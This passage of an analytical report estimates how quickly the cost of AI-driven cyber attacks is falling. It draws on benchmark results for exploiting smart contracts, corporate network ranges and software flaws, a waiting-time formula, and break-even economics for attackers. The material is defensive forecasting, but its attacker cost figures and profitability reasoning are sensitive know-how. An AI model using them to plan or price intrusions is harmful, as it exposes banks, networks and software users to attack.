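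The high prices of flagship models are a poor guide to the cost of a fixed level of capability. The forum essay *Commodifying thinking* notes that Claude Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, ten times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching any fixed score fell.

Many prices were falling by the summer. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its range, by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It cut the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and left Sol's unchanged. Luna had been on sale for three weeks, while price cuts often come months after a launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports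 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks.

OpenAI attributes its price cuts to efficiency, but the gains it has quantified are too small to explain them. Even if the 20% saving in serving costs and the 15% gain in token generation are separate, together they reduce costs only about 1.4-fold, while Luna's price fell fivefold. OpenAI did not lower the price of Sol, the model whose serving costs it reports cutting. It may have found larger savings for Luna that it has not described. Otherwise, much of the price cut must have reduced its margin. Axios points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models as a reason for the cuts.

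The cut greatly affects estimates of the long-term rate. OpenAI reports that Luna matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, a 17-fold fall. If that comparison uses the new price, the figure three weeks earlier would have been 30%, a fall of just over threefold. The 725-fold drop that Roodman and Bye report for a GPQA Diamond score almost certainly relies on the lower price, because at Luna's launch price their cost of $0.0004 per question would have paid for fewer than 70 tokens of output. Without the cut, that drop would have been about 145-fold, or around 30-fold a year instead of 80-fold.

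Luna was unusual in becoming so much cheaper after its launch. Of the 203 models that Zhu priced in both July and August 2026, 72% kept the same price. Zhu's main index, which shows no decline in 2026, ends in July and so largely misses the effect of OpenAI's price cut.

The cut also made Luna cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models, according to OpenAI's finance chief. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) sees the falling price of closed models as one reason why open-weight rivals threaten them less than it appears. If he is right, open-weight prices may stop being a good guide to the lowest available cost. A closed developer might charge less than its open-weight rivals because it is more efficient or because it is selling at a loss to win customers, and prices alone do not show which.

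### What buyers pay and what a capability costs

The average price that buyers pay can fall without any capability getting cheaper. If a company switches from a model costing $10 per million tokens to one costing $2, its average price falls 80% even though neither model's price has changed. An attacker who needs the $10 model would save nothing. Average prices can also rise while last year's capabilities become cheaper, because customers upgrade to more expensive models.

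This matters for one of the most widely reported figures of 2026. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* tracks what US businesses pay for AI, using data from the company's corporate spending platform. The average price per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. That pace is equivalent to a 2.9-fold fall per year, but it exaggerates the trend because March was the year's peak.

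Part of the fall came from customers choosing cheaper models. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to 45% in September, and businesses told Ramp that they were setting cheaper models as the default for their staff. That shift would have lowered the average price by at most 15%, even if the other models had been free. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that, since the start of August, the average had fallen 38% for OpenAI's customers and 22% for Anthropic's. The rest could reflect price cuts, switching among frontier models or among the others, or a larger share of cached tokens. Ramp's chief economist told Roytburg that both price cuts and switching played a part.

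Ramp's index is evidence that the market became more competitive in 2026, but it cannot be used to estimate the factor by which the cost of a cyber capability falls each year.

### Limits to further decline

Epoch AI thinks it likely that models below some number of parameters cannot have strong general agentic capabilities, however well developers distil them. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the individual experts in mixture-of-experts models may also stop being useful if they are too small. Nobody knows where such a limit lies for cyber tasks.

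Luna's results suggest that the cheapest models have not reached their limit for many kinds of professional work. OpenAI's documentation, *GPT-5.6 Luna*, places the model roughly at the level of the earlier "nano" models, the smallest in the range. Yet OpenAI reports that Luna outperforms Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at a cost per task nearly 99% lower. There are reasons to doubt that this result would carry over to a long attack, since Luna recalls long texts poorly and distilled models are brittle.

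Progress in algorithms may also slow if models stop growing. Tadepalli describes a study that retrained older model designs with and without individual innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. The rest came from changes whose benefits depend on how much computation the developer uses. These results concern training, so they are only indirect evidence about the cost of running a model, but they suggest that small models may not benefit fully from methods that work well in large ones.

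Some current prices may not last. According to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*, analysts expected OpenAI to spend $14 billion more than it earned in 2026, and Microsoft reportedly supplied it with computing power at below-market rates. Investors may demand higher prices once the large developers are publicly traded. Alibaba offered its Qwen-3.6 model free through OpenRouter, but Gundlach and colleagues exclude free models from their data because such offers are generally promotions.

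AI companies also have limited room to lower their margins. Axios puts Anthropic's margin at about 40% in 2025. At that margin, a company can cut prices by 40%, a factor of 1.7, before it sells below cost. It might have more room on a particular model, since margins can vary widely between models, but it cannot repeat the cut every year.

Subsidies are less of a concern for open-weight models, because users can run them on rented chips if sellers raise their prices. Once an open-weight model has a capability, the cost of running the model this way roughly caps the capability's price, although that cost changes with the cost of hardware.

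### Which part of the decline is safest to extrapolate?

Two years after a model first reaches a score, the price decline that Roodman measured slows to 4.7-fold a year, almost the same as the MIT estimates of 4.6 and 4.7 for open-weight models. One would expect this if prices first fall quickly as rivals catch up and then fall more slowly as the underlying technology improves. The agreement could be a coincidence, given the wide intervals and different benchmarks, but it makes a long-run rate of four- to fivefold a year more credible.

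Thinner margins cannot account for all of the faster early decline. Prices fell about 350-fold over those two years, 16 times as much as they would have at a constant rate of 4.7-fold a year. For margins alone to explain the difference, developers would have to launch new capabilities at around 16 times what they cost to provide. That is hard to reconcile with internal figures, reported by Fast Company Middle East, that put the cost of serving models at more than half of revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic. More plausibly, developers first reach a new level of capability with large models and long reasoning, then find a cheaper way to reach it. Much of that saving can be made only once for each capability, and it depends on somebody building a small model that is good at the task.

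The roughly threefold annual fall from algorithms is the safest part to extrapolate. Hardware should add a factor of about 1.3 or 1.4 over several years, but a chip shortage can cancel that for a year or more. The early catch-up is better treated as a single large drop of uncertain size than as part of a permanent rate. A threefold annual fall is the best-supported assumption for the long run, but a faster fall is the more cautious assumption for defenders. A $300 attack would cost $100 after a year at the threefold rate and $23 at the recent average of 13-fold.

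## Have cyber tasks become cheaper at the same rate?

Cyber tasks have become cheaper for AI agents, but the published figures are too few and too noisy to show whether costs have fallen as fast as the 13-fold a year that Roodman and Bye found in mathematics, science and games. The annual reduction factor ranges from about 3 to about 9,000, depending on which two models one compares. The evidence on tokens, prices and success rates also comes from different tests, so one can't simply multiply them.

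### Tokens per success

The most detailed token data come from SCONE-bench, a test of attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that automatically hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Their code is usually public. A flaw can let an attacker withdraw other people's funds directly, so researchers can put a dollar value on each attack.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues published the benchmark in December 2025 through two research training programs, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. They collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025 and gave ten models up to eight attempts at each. Each attempt lasted up to an hour and ran on a simulated copy of the blockchain. Together, the models produced working attacks on 207 of the contracts, or 51%.

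Xiao and colleagues also estimated how many tokens a successful attack took. The median fell 70.2% across four generations of Anthropic's Claude models. It fell 65.8% from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just under six months later. If each fall took six months, the annual rates would be about 11-fold and 8.5-fold. In their conclusion, they describe a slower decline of roughly 22% every two months, or 4.4-fold a year, and don't reconcile it with the other figures.

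The study leaves out Anthropic's price cut between the two Opus models, from $15 to $5 per million input tokens and from $75 to $25 per million output tokens. Together, the threefold price cut and the 2.9-fold fall in tokens make a successful attack 8.8 times cheaper in six months, a rate of about 77-fold a year. The price did not keep falling with the next model, Opus 4.6. AISI found that a 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 with both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

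A more serious limitation of the token figures is that they cover only successful attacks. A second experiment shows why this matters. In October 2025, the team ran agents on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both found two new flaws.

| Scan with GPT-5 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of one run on each of 2,849 contracts | $3,476 |
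| Average cost per run | $1.22 |
| Cost per vulnerable contract found | $1,738 |
| Average simulated revenue per attack | $1,847 |
| Average profit per attack | $109 |

Almost all of the $3,476 was spent on runs that found nothing. If the two successful runs cost about the average, using 70% fewer tokens in them would have saved less than $2. Newer models make such a scan much cheaper only if they also stop sooner on contracts they can't exploit, or if they find flaws that GPT-5 missed. Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers could also save money by screening out unpromising contracts first, but an index of AI prices would not reflect that saving.

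The $1,738 is very uncertain because it rests on two finds. Two finds are compatible with a true average of about 0.24 to 7.2 per scan, or a cost per find of roughly $480 to $14,000. The revenue was also uncertain. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker exploited it independently, and an anonymous security researcher rescued the money exposed by the other. Still, the margin was so thin that modest savings would have had a large effect on profit. Halving the cost of the scan would have raised the average profit from $109 to $978.

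*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., May 2026) updated SCONE-bench with 12 attacks reported since the start of the year. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts, for $35 million in simulated revenue, about 75% more than the next-best model. Among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, revenue had doubled every 0.7 months. Revenue measures what models can steal, not what the attempts cost, and a few large contracts can dominate it, as in the 2025 study, where two contracts accounted for 92% of the value. The update gives no token counts or costs for SCONE-bench, so it can't extend the trend in tokens per success.

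AISI has indirect evidence from a wider range of tasks. It gives every model a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and estimates how long a task, measured in human expert time, the model can complete with 80% success. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this length doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, or grew 5.9-fold a year, and two models released in April 2026 then beat the trend. Because the budget is fixed, newer models were doing about six times as much expert work with the same number of tokens each year. This fits the SCONE-bench range of 4- to 11-fold, though completing longer tasks is not quite the same as completing a given task more cheaply, and AISI's longest estimates rest on only six tasks.

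### Prices at matched ability

The most direct way to track the price of a fixed level of cyber capability is to compare the costs of an old model and a new one that perform equally well. AISI did this in July 2026 with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

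AISI's results on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, allow a third comparison. With the same limit of 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 got about as far along the attack chain as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. Neither model finished the attack, so the comparison covers the price of getting equally far, not the price of completing it.

| Older model | Newer model | Basis of cost | Older cost | Newer cost | Annual factor between release dates | Annual factor from older release to July 2026 |
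|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | One narrow task | $15.17 | $6.12 | 15 | 9 |
| Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | One narrow task | $12.50 | $0.28 | 9,100 | 300 |
| Opus 4.5 | GLM-5.2 | One 100-million-token run | $85 | $46 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

A factor of 9,100 would cut the cost of a $300 attack to 3 cents within a year. It comes from a 45-fold fall in advertised prices over five months, annualized by raising 45 to the power 2.4. The 45-fold difference is real, but the annualized figure reflects DeepSeek's pricing more than the passage of time. GLM-5.2 came out about two months after V4-Pro and cost 39 times as much to run for 100 million tokens, so comparing only those two models would suggest that open-weight prices were rising steeply.

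The choice of dates matters almost as much. AISI used the prices in force when it wrote, which may differ from the prices at release, so the last column of the table counts the months from the older model's release to July 2026. This change alone lowers the DeepSeek factor from 9,100 to 300.

V4-Pro's low cost per task came from its low token price. Its price for 100 million tokens was about 71 times lower than that of Opus 4.5, but its cost per task was only 45 times lower. If the mix of cached and uncached tokens was similar in both tests, V4-Pro used about 1.6 times as many tokens per task as Opus 4.5. Under the same assumption, GLM-5.2 used about a quarter fewer tokens per task than Opus 4.6.

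AISI's comparison on narrow tasks includes only tasks that both models solved every time. This simplifies the comparison, because cost per run equals cost per success when there are no failures, but it leaves out harder tasks, where the newer model might fail more often and cost much more per success. The comparison also uses the prices advertised by the models' developers, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies and warns that actual costs may differ.

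The comparison on The Last Ones is closest to the long attacks that matter most, and it shows by far the slowest fall in price. The price fell by a factor of about 3 a year, in line with the 4.7 that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for software repair, the nearest non-cyber equivalent. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it is weak evidence for any rate, but it does suggest that prices for narrow tasks are a poor guide to prices for whole attacks.

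### What a solved task cost in July 2026

The saving from an open-weight model depends heavily on the provider. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested many of the same models on Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from professional hacking competitions. Each model had three attempts at each challenge, with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt for most models. For open-weight models, the paper averaged the prices of three providers.

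Their published cost per solved challenge divides the total cost of all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved in one round, so it is three times the expected cost per success. The table instead divides the total cost by the number of successful runs.

| Model | Success rate | Runs refused | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | None | $0.48 |
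| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 of 117 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 of 117 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (limit of $0.75) | 43.9% | None | $1.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $0.14 |

V4-Pro cost more than three times as much per success here as GPT-5.5, although it looked 45 times cheaper than a closed model in AISI's comparison. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks, spending limits and rival models all differ. But a buyer who pays the average provider's price may get none of the saving that DeepSeek's own price list implies.

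Sol's 14 cents is an artefact of its refusals. The model refused nine attempts in ten, and because a refusal costs almost nothing, the few successes look very cheap. An attacker can't simply try again, as is usually assumed, if the model will refuse the same task every time. Sol's success rate rose to 87.2% after OpenAI verified the testers' account, although Kassianik and colleagues caution that other conditions may have changed between the two sets of runs.

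Luna is a small example of falling cyber costs. At launch it cost a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5 but slightly more per success on Cybench. These runs all predate 30 July, when OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. If the cut applied equally to cached tokens, the same runs would afterwards have cost about 9 cents per success, less than a quarter of GPT-5.5's cost. Moving a study's end date from mid-July to August would therefore have changed the measured saving from none to more than 75%. The two models are not equally capable, however, since Luna's success rate was 15 percentage points lower.

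When Kassianik and colleagues applied a spending cap of $0.80 per run to V4 Flash's results, its success rate fell from 86.4% to 76.1% and its cost per success fell from 48 to 34 cents. The extra successes gained by spending beyond the cap cost about $1.50 each. Cheaper tokens bring more of these expensive successes within a fixed budget, so an attacker may use part of a price fall to succeed more often instead of spending less.

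Defensive work was different. On a test of security incident investigation, doubling V4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. This could mean that cheaper tokens help attackers more than investigators, but the test is old and public, and GPT-5.5 earned 55% of the points from the questions alone, with no access to the evidence.

### Success rates

On long attacks, much of the recent saving has come from agents failing less often. In April 2026, the best result on The Last Ones was from Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in three of ten runs. AISI reports that a newer version of the same model completed it in six of ten. By July, the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten runs, according to UK AISI and CAISI.

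If the cost of a run stays the same, the cost per success halves when successes rise from three in ten to six in ten, and falls 2.3-fold when they rise to seven in ten. The actual saving is probably larger because a successful run stops early. Suppose a successful run uses 60 million tokens and a failed one uses the full 100 million. Ten runs with three successes then use 880 million tokens, or 293 million per success. With seven successes, they use 720 million, or 103 million per success, a 2.9-fold reduction.

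Ten runs are too few to measure this precisely. If two equally good versions of a model finished nine of twenty runs between them, a split at least as uneven as three and six would still occur more than a third of the time. Results are unstable even for a single model. GPT-5.5 finished the range once in ten attempts in the tests OpenAI reported at its release, and three times in ten in AISI's later results. Taken at face value, this would mean that the cost of finishing the range with the same model fell to a third.

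The improvement also cannot continue for long. A 2.3-fold cut in three months would be about 30-fold a year, but a model that already succeeds seven times in ten can reduce its cost per success by at most another factor of 1.4 through perfect reliability, if the cost per run stays the same. Making each run cheaper may save more. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run on Zero Energy cost about $50, less than a third of the $168 median. It also reports a set-up error that gave the model a head start, so an entirely unaided attack could cost more.

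Irregular's tests of successive OpenAI models come closest to a continuous record of cyber costs. On CyScenarioBench, a set of 11 long attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 9% with GPT-5.4 to 26% with GPT-5.5, and cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7. The 2.9-fold rise in success rate is enough to account for the whole saving, so the average GPT-5.5 run probably cost about the same as a GPT-5.4 run or slightly more. This inference is rough because Irregular averages its figures over different challenges.

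Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the next model, Sol, had a cost per success similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. Sol succeeded on 28% of CyScenarioBench, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI charged the same token prices for both, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-5.6*. One new flagship cut the cost per success almost threefold and the next did not reduce it, so an annual rate calculated from either step alone would be badly wrong.

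Some of the largest changes in cost can't be expressed as a rate because the older model never solved the task. FrontierCyber is Irregular's test of finding new flaws in real, commercially available software and hardware. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. For the at least 52 challenges that only GPT-6 Astra solved, the measured cost per success went from infinite to finite, so a price trend can start only with that model.

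This kind of progress does lower the average cost of finding a flaw for someone searching many targets. In a year, the share of SCONE-bench contracts that models could exploit rose from 2% to 56%, counting only contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. The later figure combines the results of three models with up to eight attempts each, so it overstates what one run would achieve. But if each run costs the same, finding 28 times as many flaws makes each one 28 times cheaper to find, even with no change in token prices.

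### How to build a price series for cyber capability

A proper estimate would track the lowest cost of reaching the same level of cyber ability over many months and models. This is hard mainly because evaluators keep replacing their tests as models master them, so few models have taken the same tests. An old test also doesn't show which of two models is more capable if both get everything right.

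An ability scale solves much of this problem. It uses the results of many overlapping tests to estimate how able each model is and how difficult each task is, so models can share a scale without having taken all the same tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In its simplest form, such a scale follows this equation:

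**probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((b − θ) ÷ 400))**

Here, θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. When θ is 400 points higher than b, the odds of success are ten to one, or a 91% chance.

The scale can also be used to work out when a weaker model costs less per success. Suppose a strong model succeeds on a task 60% of the time, and a cheaper one is 200 points below it. The cheaper model's odds of success are lower by a factor of about 3.2, so it succeeds 32% of the time. It costs less per success if each of its runs costs less than 54% as much as the strong model's. On a very hard task, where the strong model seldom succeeds, each run would have to cost less than about a third as much.

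Epoch AI has built a similar index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks and used it in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) to estimate that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw, and few test whether it can find one, so a price series based on this index would mainly describe the cost of exploitation.

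To turn such a scale into prices, evaluators would need to record the full cost of every run, including failed ones, at the prices charged on that date. They would then choose a level, such as GPT-5.5's ability in April 2026. For each later month, they would compare all the models at or above that level and find the lowest expected cost per success on a fixed set of tasks. Fitting a line to those costs, as Epoch AI did with token prices, would give the annual reduction factor.

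With data on enough models, evaluators could also use the regression that Gundlach and colleagues applied to other benchmarks, replacing the logit of the score with θ. This substitution is natural because the logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the ability scale also measures log-odds, though in different units. The regression uses every model, including those that fall between the chosen levels.

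Several choices would affect the answer. Evaluators would need to test each model at several token budgets to find its cheapest setting. They would also have to decide whether to count a closed model with its safeguards off, since an ordinary customer can't buy that version. They would need to date prices carefully too, because published costs can rely on an earlier model's prices. For example, the costs OpenAI published from Irregular's tests of GPT-5.2 assume GPT-5's token prices.

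Keeping separate series for narrow tasks and long attacks would also be safer. GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on its ranges. A single ability score would hide this difference, which an attacker would have to pay for. Sparse testing also makes some scores unreliable. CAISI's estimate for Kimi K3 rests on one benchmark and has a wider margin of error than those for other models.

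It is unclear whether anyone has published such a series. Epoch AI's index and CAISI's scale measure ability without run costs, while AISI's matched pairs and the Cybench results include costs but cover only a few months. Much of the necessary data already exists. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, and its public leaderboard lists spending and results for each model, as Cheng and colleagues show. Epoch AI's index already includes that benchmark. Irregular has costs and success rates for several generations of OpenAI models on the same suites, so it could probably produce a first estimate for long attacks without running new tests.

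## How long until a capability that costs hundreds of dollars costs almost nothing?

An attack capability that costs $300 per success today will cost $1 in about two and a half years if its cost falls tenfold each year, in just over five years if it falls threefold each year, and in about 20 months if it falls thirtyfold each year. The evidence on long agentic tasks is compatible with all three rates, so a single date would be misleading.

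### The waiting-time formula

A capability that costs C today and has an annual reduction factor of r reaches its target price, P, after t years, when C ÷ rᵗ equals P. The target price is the cost per success at which the capability counts as trivially cheap for a stated kind of attacker. Taking logarithms gives:

**waiting time in years = log(C ÷ P) ÷ log(r)**

The logarithms can be in any base, as long as the numerator and denominator use the same one. If the price falls from $300 to $1 by a factor of 10 per year, the base-10 logarithms of 300 and 10 are 2.48 and 1, so the wait is 2.48 years.

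| Annual reduction factor | Years from $300 to $100 | To $10 | To $1 | To 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 13 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

At a constant rate of price decline, dividing the target price by ten adds the same amount of time whatever the starting cost. It adds one year if prices fall by a factor of 10 per year, about two years if they fall by a factor of 3, and eight months if they fall by a factor of 30.

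Rearranging the formula gives the annual rate of decline needed to reach a target cost by a given date. To go from $300 to $1 in one year, the cost would have to fall 300-fold. Over two years, it would have to fall about 17-fold a year, and over five years, about 3-fold a year. This helps someone with a fixed planning horizon, because it may be easier to judge whether a 17-fold annual fall is plausible than to choose a single best estimate of the rate.

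The formula assumes that costs fall at a constant rate, but Roodman and Bye found that they fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level. If the annual decline slows from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over the first two years, as in their data, a new $300 capability reaches $10 in 11 months and $1 in 1.9 years. A $300 capability that models have had for two years, and whose cost now falls 4.7-fold a year, takes 2.2 years to reach $10 and 3.7 years to reach $1.

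### Why the answer is a range of dates

Uncertainty in the rate of price decline makes the date uncertain too. The waiting times below are for a fall from $300 to $1 at the rates Gundlach and colleagues estimated, using their 90% intervals.

| Benchmark | Central estimate | Fast end of interval | Slow end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 3.4 years | 2.3 years | 6.4 years |
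| AIME (mathematics) | 2.3 years | 1.8 years | 3.4 years |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 3.7 years | 1.6 years | Never |

The "never" for software repair, the closest of the three to cyber work, comes from an annual factor of 0.68, which means the price rises 47% a year. At that rate it never reaches the target, and the formula gives a negative number. This end of the interval is due more to the small sample (13 data points) than to any real prospect of rising costs, although costs could stay flat for a long time.

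Treating the interval as a rough probability distribution, with the logarithm of the factor following a bell curve, gives about a one-in-eight chance that the cost falls from $300 to $1 within two years. The chance is 38% within three years and 63% within five, and there is about a 9% chance that the cost never falls that far. The median wait is 3.7 years, but the spread is wide, and there is no meaningful average because some of the possible waits are infinite. These odds account only for the statistical error in the software-repair rate, not for the risk that cyber costs follow a different rate.

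The wait also depends on which models are sampled. Including poor-value models lowers Gundlach and colleagues' factor for software repair from 4.7 to 1.6 and lengthens the wait from 3.7 to 12 years, though the shorter wait is more relevant to an attacker.

#### The rate matters more than the starting cost

Evaluators can usually measure today's cost to within a factor of a few, and an error of that size has little effect on a long projection. Doubling the starting cost delays the date by one halving time, which is 3.6 months if prices fall tenfold a year. The two Irregular challenges that cost $224 and $965 per success differ more than fourfold in price, but at that rate the more expensive one would reach any given target only about eight months after the cheaper one.

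An error in the rate of decline shifts the projected date much more than an error in the starting cost. For a fall from $300 to $1, assuming the cost drops by a factor of 10 each year when the true factor is 3 puts the date 2.7 years too early. If the factor of 10 were correct, an evaluator would have to record $300 for a capability that cost about $156,000 to be wrong by the same amount.

The wait is also more sensitive to errors in the factor when prices fall slowly. Lowering the factor from 3 to 2 adds three years, while raising it from 10 to 30 subtracts less than ten months. The late end of a projected range is therefore much less certain than the early end.

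An error in the starting cost matters more when the target is close to it. If a capability costs $20 and the target is $10, an evaluator who mistakenly records $40 doubles the estimated wait. Assuming that prices fall by a factor of 3 when they actually fall by a factor of 10 over the same period has about the same effect.

### Choosing the target price

No single price is trivially cheap for every attacker. A capability may be cheap enough at $1,000 per success against a bank and too expensive at $5 against a random home router, because the target price depends on what a success is worth:

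**break-even price = average gain per success − all other costs per success**

Suppose that one in every hundred successful intrusions into a bank lets the attacker steal $500,000 and the others yield nothing. The average gain is $5,000, so an attacker who spends $1,000 on AI for each intrusion still profits if other costs are below $4,000. If control of a home router earns $2 and other costs are $1.50, the attacker can spend at most 50 cents on AI without losing money. A $300 capability is already cheap enough to use against the bank, and if its price falls tenfold each year, it will be cheap enough to use against the router in 2.8 years.

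The attacker's budget sets a separate limit. Irregular argues that operations costing $100 or even $1,000 remain within reach of the attackers it worries about most, who have limited resources and try many targets. By that standard, $300 is already cheap, though perhaps not for a large-scale attack. An attacker with $5,000 who wants 500 successful intrusions can spend at most $10 on each, regardless of how much each would earn.

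Evaluators seldom know what criminals earn from an attack, except in special cases such as the smart contracts in SCONE-bench, but they can sometimes find a stand-in. For websites, this could be the bug bounty, the reward an organisation pays someone for reporting a flaw.

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* lists bounties ranging from $2,000 to $27,500 for eight of the ten real flaws its tasks were modelled on. A bounty hunter gains the bounty, but a criminal might earn much more from the same flaw, or nothing, so the bounty is only a rough guide to the order of magnitude of an attacker's gain.

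A cautious evaluator could state several target prices and give a range of dates for each. If prices fall by a factor of 3 to 30 each year, a $300 capability reaches $100 in four months to a year, $10 in one to three years, and $1 in 1.7 to 5.2 years. The range for $100 is narrow enough to plan around, but the range for $1 is so wide that mostly its early end is useful.

### Projections from measured costs

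One of the clearest starting points is an experiment that the security researcher Sean Heelan reported in January 2026 in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, in this case a previously unknown one in a small piece of software. GPT-5.2 solved all six versions of the problem and Opus 4.5 solved four. Heelan gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens. A full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30, so ten runs cost at most about $300.

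GPT-5.2 solved the hardest version in just over three hours, using 50 million tokens at a cost of about $50. Heelan ran four agents in parallel and puts the true cost nearer $150. The higher figure is the better starting cost, since nobody could have known in advance which of the four runs to pay for. Starting from $50 would make every projected date about six months earlier if prices fall by a factor of 10 each year, or a full year earlier if they fall by a factor of 3.

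The starting cost can depend heavily on what counts as success, as Anthropic's search for new flaws shows. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that they ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of under $20,000, or less than $20 a run. They found one flaw they considered the most critical, along with several dozen other findings.

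The run that found the critical flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. The cost per success was up to $20,000 if only a flaw that serious counts as a success, or up to $500 if every finding counts and there were about 40. A similar search of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000.

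Anthropic has also reported turning a known Linux flaw into a working exploit in under a day for less than $2,000, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. One success doesn't show how often similar attempts would fail, so the expected cost of an exploit could be higher.

The table projects how long each of these costs will take to fall to $10, counting from the date of the result. It treats upper limits as actual costs. For comparison, it includes GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of breaking into Zero Energy.

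| Starting point | Cost | Years to $10 at a factor of 3 | At a factor of 10 | At a factor of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heelan's hardest task, January 2026 | $150 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | $168 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| OpenBSD, any finding, April 2026 | $500 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Linux exploit, 2026 | $2,000 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| OpenBSD, most critical flaw only, April 2026 | $20,000 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

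For Zero Energy, these waits end between autumn 2027 and summer 2029. If its cost follows the pattern that Roodman and Bye found for newly reached levels, it will reach $10 in about nine months, slightly before the earliest of those dates. Eleven months after Heelan's experiment, the projected cost of his task is about $55 if prices fall by a factor of 3 a year, $18 if they fall by a factor of 10 and under $7 if they fall by a factor of 30. Rerunning the task with current models would show which projection is closest.

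A $10 target is probably too strict for the last two rows. An attacker has to break into each network separately, but can use one exploit against every machine that runs the same vulnerable software. If an exploit works on 10,000 machines and each is worth 50 cents to the attacker, the break-even price is $5,000. A $2,000 exploit is already below that price, and a $20,000 search would fall to $5,000 in seven months if prices drop by a factor of 10 a year, or in 15 months if they drop by a factor of 3.

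Many simpler attacks already cost very little. In the Wiz and Irregular tests, which used models from mid to late 2025, agents solved nine of the ten website tasks. Counting failed runs, six cost less than $1 per success and three cost between $1 and $10. Where the original flaw had earned a bounty, the AI cost was at most 1/500 of the bounty.

These low costs depended on telling the agent which website to attack. When Wiz Research and Irregular gave agents the whole domain and let them choose, the agents solved fewer tasks and the cost per success rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5, though it stayed within $10. If costs fall tenfold a year, a 2.5-fold increase would be offset in less than five months. No agent solved the tenth task in any run, so it had no finite starting cost from which the formula could project a date.

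### Testing the method on past prices

One way to check the method is to project an older model's cost forward and compare the result with what a newer model of similar ability actually cost. Gundlach and colleagues summarise their findings as a 5- to 10-fold fall in cost each year. The first three rows below apply that range to AISI's pairs of closed and open-weight models, and the last applies it to Zero Energy.

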